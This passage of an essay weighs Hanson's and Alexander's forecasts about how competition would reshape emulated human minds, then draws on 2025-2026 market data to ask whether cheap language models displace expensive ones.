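Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sex drive, which takes up time and attention. Alexander expects this to happen almost immediately, and then imagines employers giving every worker the equivalent of a powerful stimulant, which they could apply only to the parts of the brain that help with concentration. Ems would have no bodies to suffer side effects, and employers could restore a damaged em from a backup. Employers might also control an em's reward centre so that it never wanted to think about anything except its assigned task. Researchers could develop such changes quickly by testing them on thousands of identical copies.

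Alexander thinks ems would end up as parts of an "Ascended Economy", an idea based on the writings of the philosopher Nick Land. In Alexander's example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with machines. Automated banks replace its shareholders, and it stops supplying families and instead supplies lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but nobody enjoys what it produces.

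Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that many human habits are more useful than they look. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind can notice a hidden problem or opportunity. Workers who build good relationships often do better than those who think only about the next task, and love and sex can help form those relationships. These habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects employers to repair and repurpose them rather than start again. He offers Alexander, who writes long, careful essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist, as an example of a worker they would want to copy more or less unchanged.

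This reply works well when applied to managers and scientists, who need judgement and have to work with others for years, but it is weaker for the short-lived copies that Hanson expects to do most em work. A copy that exists for an hour has little use for office politics or a happy marriage, even if the original worker does.

Hanson's other defence is the assumption, described earlier, that engineers could make only small changes to a copied brain. In the email exchange *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to decades-old financial software that still runs but is very hard to take apart because only the machine code survives. Rafal Smigrodzki objected that brains are much more modular than such software. As an example, he said that engineers can already use a few hundred electrodes to bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and move a limb with signals from the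 brain. Hanson answered that this one example doesn't show brains are more modular than most software.

Moving a limb this way doesn't require engineers to separate one part of a personality from another, and they might find it much harder to remove grief without harming judgement. But they wouldn't need to understand the whole brain to find useful cuts by trial and error. A reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander points out that a company needs only one em that does the same work with 10% less processing power, since copies of it could then take over a whole industry. If those copies paid 5% of their wages to the researchers who found the change, the reward would be enormous.

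Hanson doesn't claim that his forecast holds beyond the first year or two of ems, but the fastest ems would live through thousands of years in that time. Like Alexander, he expects ems' descendants to become very different eventually, so the two disagree mainly about how quickly and how far ems would change.

### What customers, owners and laws preserve

An AI built from scratch has no human nature to begin with, but people may pay to give it humanlike traits. Personality is a large part of the product for customers who use AI for roleplay, which includes interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. They found that roleplay made up about 52% of the use of open-weight models, which anyone can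 download.

The figure doesn't represent AI use in general, because open-weight models often have looser content rules, which makes them popular for fiction. Across all models, programming had grown to more than half of use. Customers may also be paying only for the appearance of human feeling. If a cheaper model can play a lonely sea captain just as convincingly, companies have no competitive reason to supply one that actually feels lonely.

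Owners may want to keep the human motives that make workers productive. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that threats would work well on ems who couldn't quit, and cites the scientists who built nuclear weapons for Stalin. Hanson replies that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical labour, and don't drive the most productive people today. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan expects ems to be upset mainly by doing a bad job for their human creators. Owners have reason to keep whichever motive works best and remove the ones that compete with it, so an em could feel devotion as strong as a loving parent's but care only about its work.

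Law can protect traits that the market wouldn't. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, for example, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. This gives developers a reason to keep AI understandable, but not to give it friendships or holidays. Laws that protected an AI's own way of life would go much further, and would have the enforcement problems Bostrom describes.

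The human mind is well matched to existing languages, companies and governments, as Hanson points out in *Can Human-Like Software Win*, so replacing it would also be disruptive. Hanson argues that once human minds can run on the same hardware as other software, they have no clear overall disadvantage against the kinds of software we know. In Hanson's view, the complaints that human minds are biased and hard to modify apply just as well to ordinary programs.

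One reader replied that most jobs need only part of a person. An em on a help line, for example, would do better if it understood a caller's anger but didn't mind insults. Another reader doubted that becoming part of a larger organisation strips away so much, because the cells in an animal's body still use many systems that first evolved in single-celled organisms, though for different purposes.

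Language models get some of the same fit from human text. Their training data is full of human languages and concepts, so they learn to communicate with people without extra work from developers. But further training can weaken these habits. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct answers, and it began to mix languages in its written reasoning. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people wanted to read the reasoning. Readability may matter less to people when most of a model's output goes to other machines.

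### Do cheap models displace expensive ones?

The market for language models partly tests whether cheap minds drive out expensive ones, because it can show what customers do when a cheaper model is available. It can't show whether competition removes leisure or love, because these models don't take time off to begin with.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) includes a June 2026 price list for language models that ranges from 3 cents to $30 per million output tokens, a factor of 1,000. If all the models worked equally well, the expensive ones would have lost their customers.

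Cheap models account for a growing share of AI use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* reports that the consulting firm Capgemini put the figure at 72% for September 2026. But these models received only 27% of the spending, because their tokens were on average 87% cheaper. Half of the executives Capgemini surveyed said they would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the cost. Expensive models can therefore shrink as a share of use, as in Bostrom's milder kind of defeat, while still earning most of the money.

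OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. The corporate-card company Ramp tracks spending by American businesses, and Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that, of those buying AI, only 6.4% use services that offer open models. But the most advanced models' share of their tokens did fall, from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for all their staff.

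Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports Ramp data on Anthropic's Fable 5, which many considered the most advanced model on sale. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Kharazian concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

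Cheaper models aren't necessarily smaller. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the open models drawing customers away from closed ones, is unusually large. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, were losing share on OpenRouter to medium and large ones, though OpenRouter can't count the small models that many people run on their own computers. The study also found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, so customers evidently don't treat the models as interchangeable.

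The market for AI models seems to be dividing into tiers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices for the cheapest tier halve about every 1.1 years, while prices for the most advanced models show no steady decline. Routine work moves to the cheap models, and customers keep paying for better ones when a mistake would cost more than the computing.

Some companies now do something like Bostrom's outsourcing. Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs as budgets come* describes software that splits a job among several models, separating the planning from the specialised steps. Thomson Reuters has moved document-review tasks from Claude to its own specialised model. The legal AI company Harvey says its new model beats leading general models on complex legal tasks.

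But both companies started with a large general model and trained it further. Thomson Reuters used one from Alibaba, and Harvey used Kimi K3. Neither combined separate modules for grammar, logic and contract law. Understanding a contract requires all three at once, along with a lot of ordinary knowledge about what people buy, promise and argue over. The companies' approach somewhat supports Bostrom's idea that abilities work best in bundles, though a model trained on much of the internet has a far wider range of knowledge than any person.

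Large models can also save computation without splitting into separate minds. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and which ones it uses varies from token to token. A mind built this way can keep a wide range of abilities without running them all at once, although it still needs enough memory to store all the parameters.

Businesses will keep paying for expensive models only while those models can do valuable work that cheap ones can't. The boundary between what expensive and cheap models can do is moving quickly. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price businesses paid per token fell by 21% in a single month. A model worth a high price for difficult programming this year may compete next year with one that does the same work for a tenth of the price.
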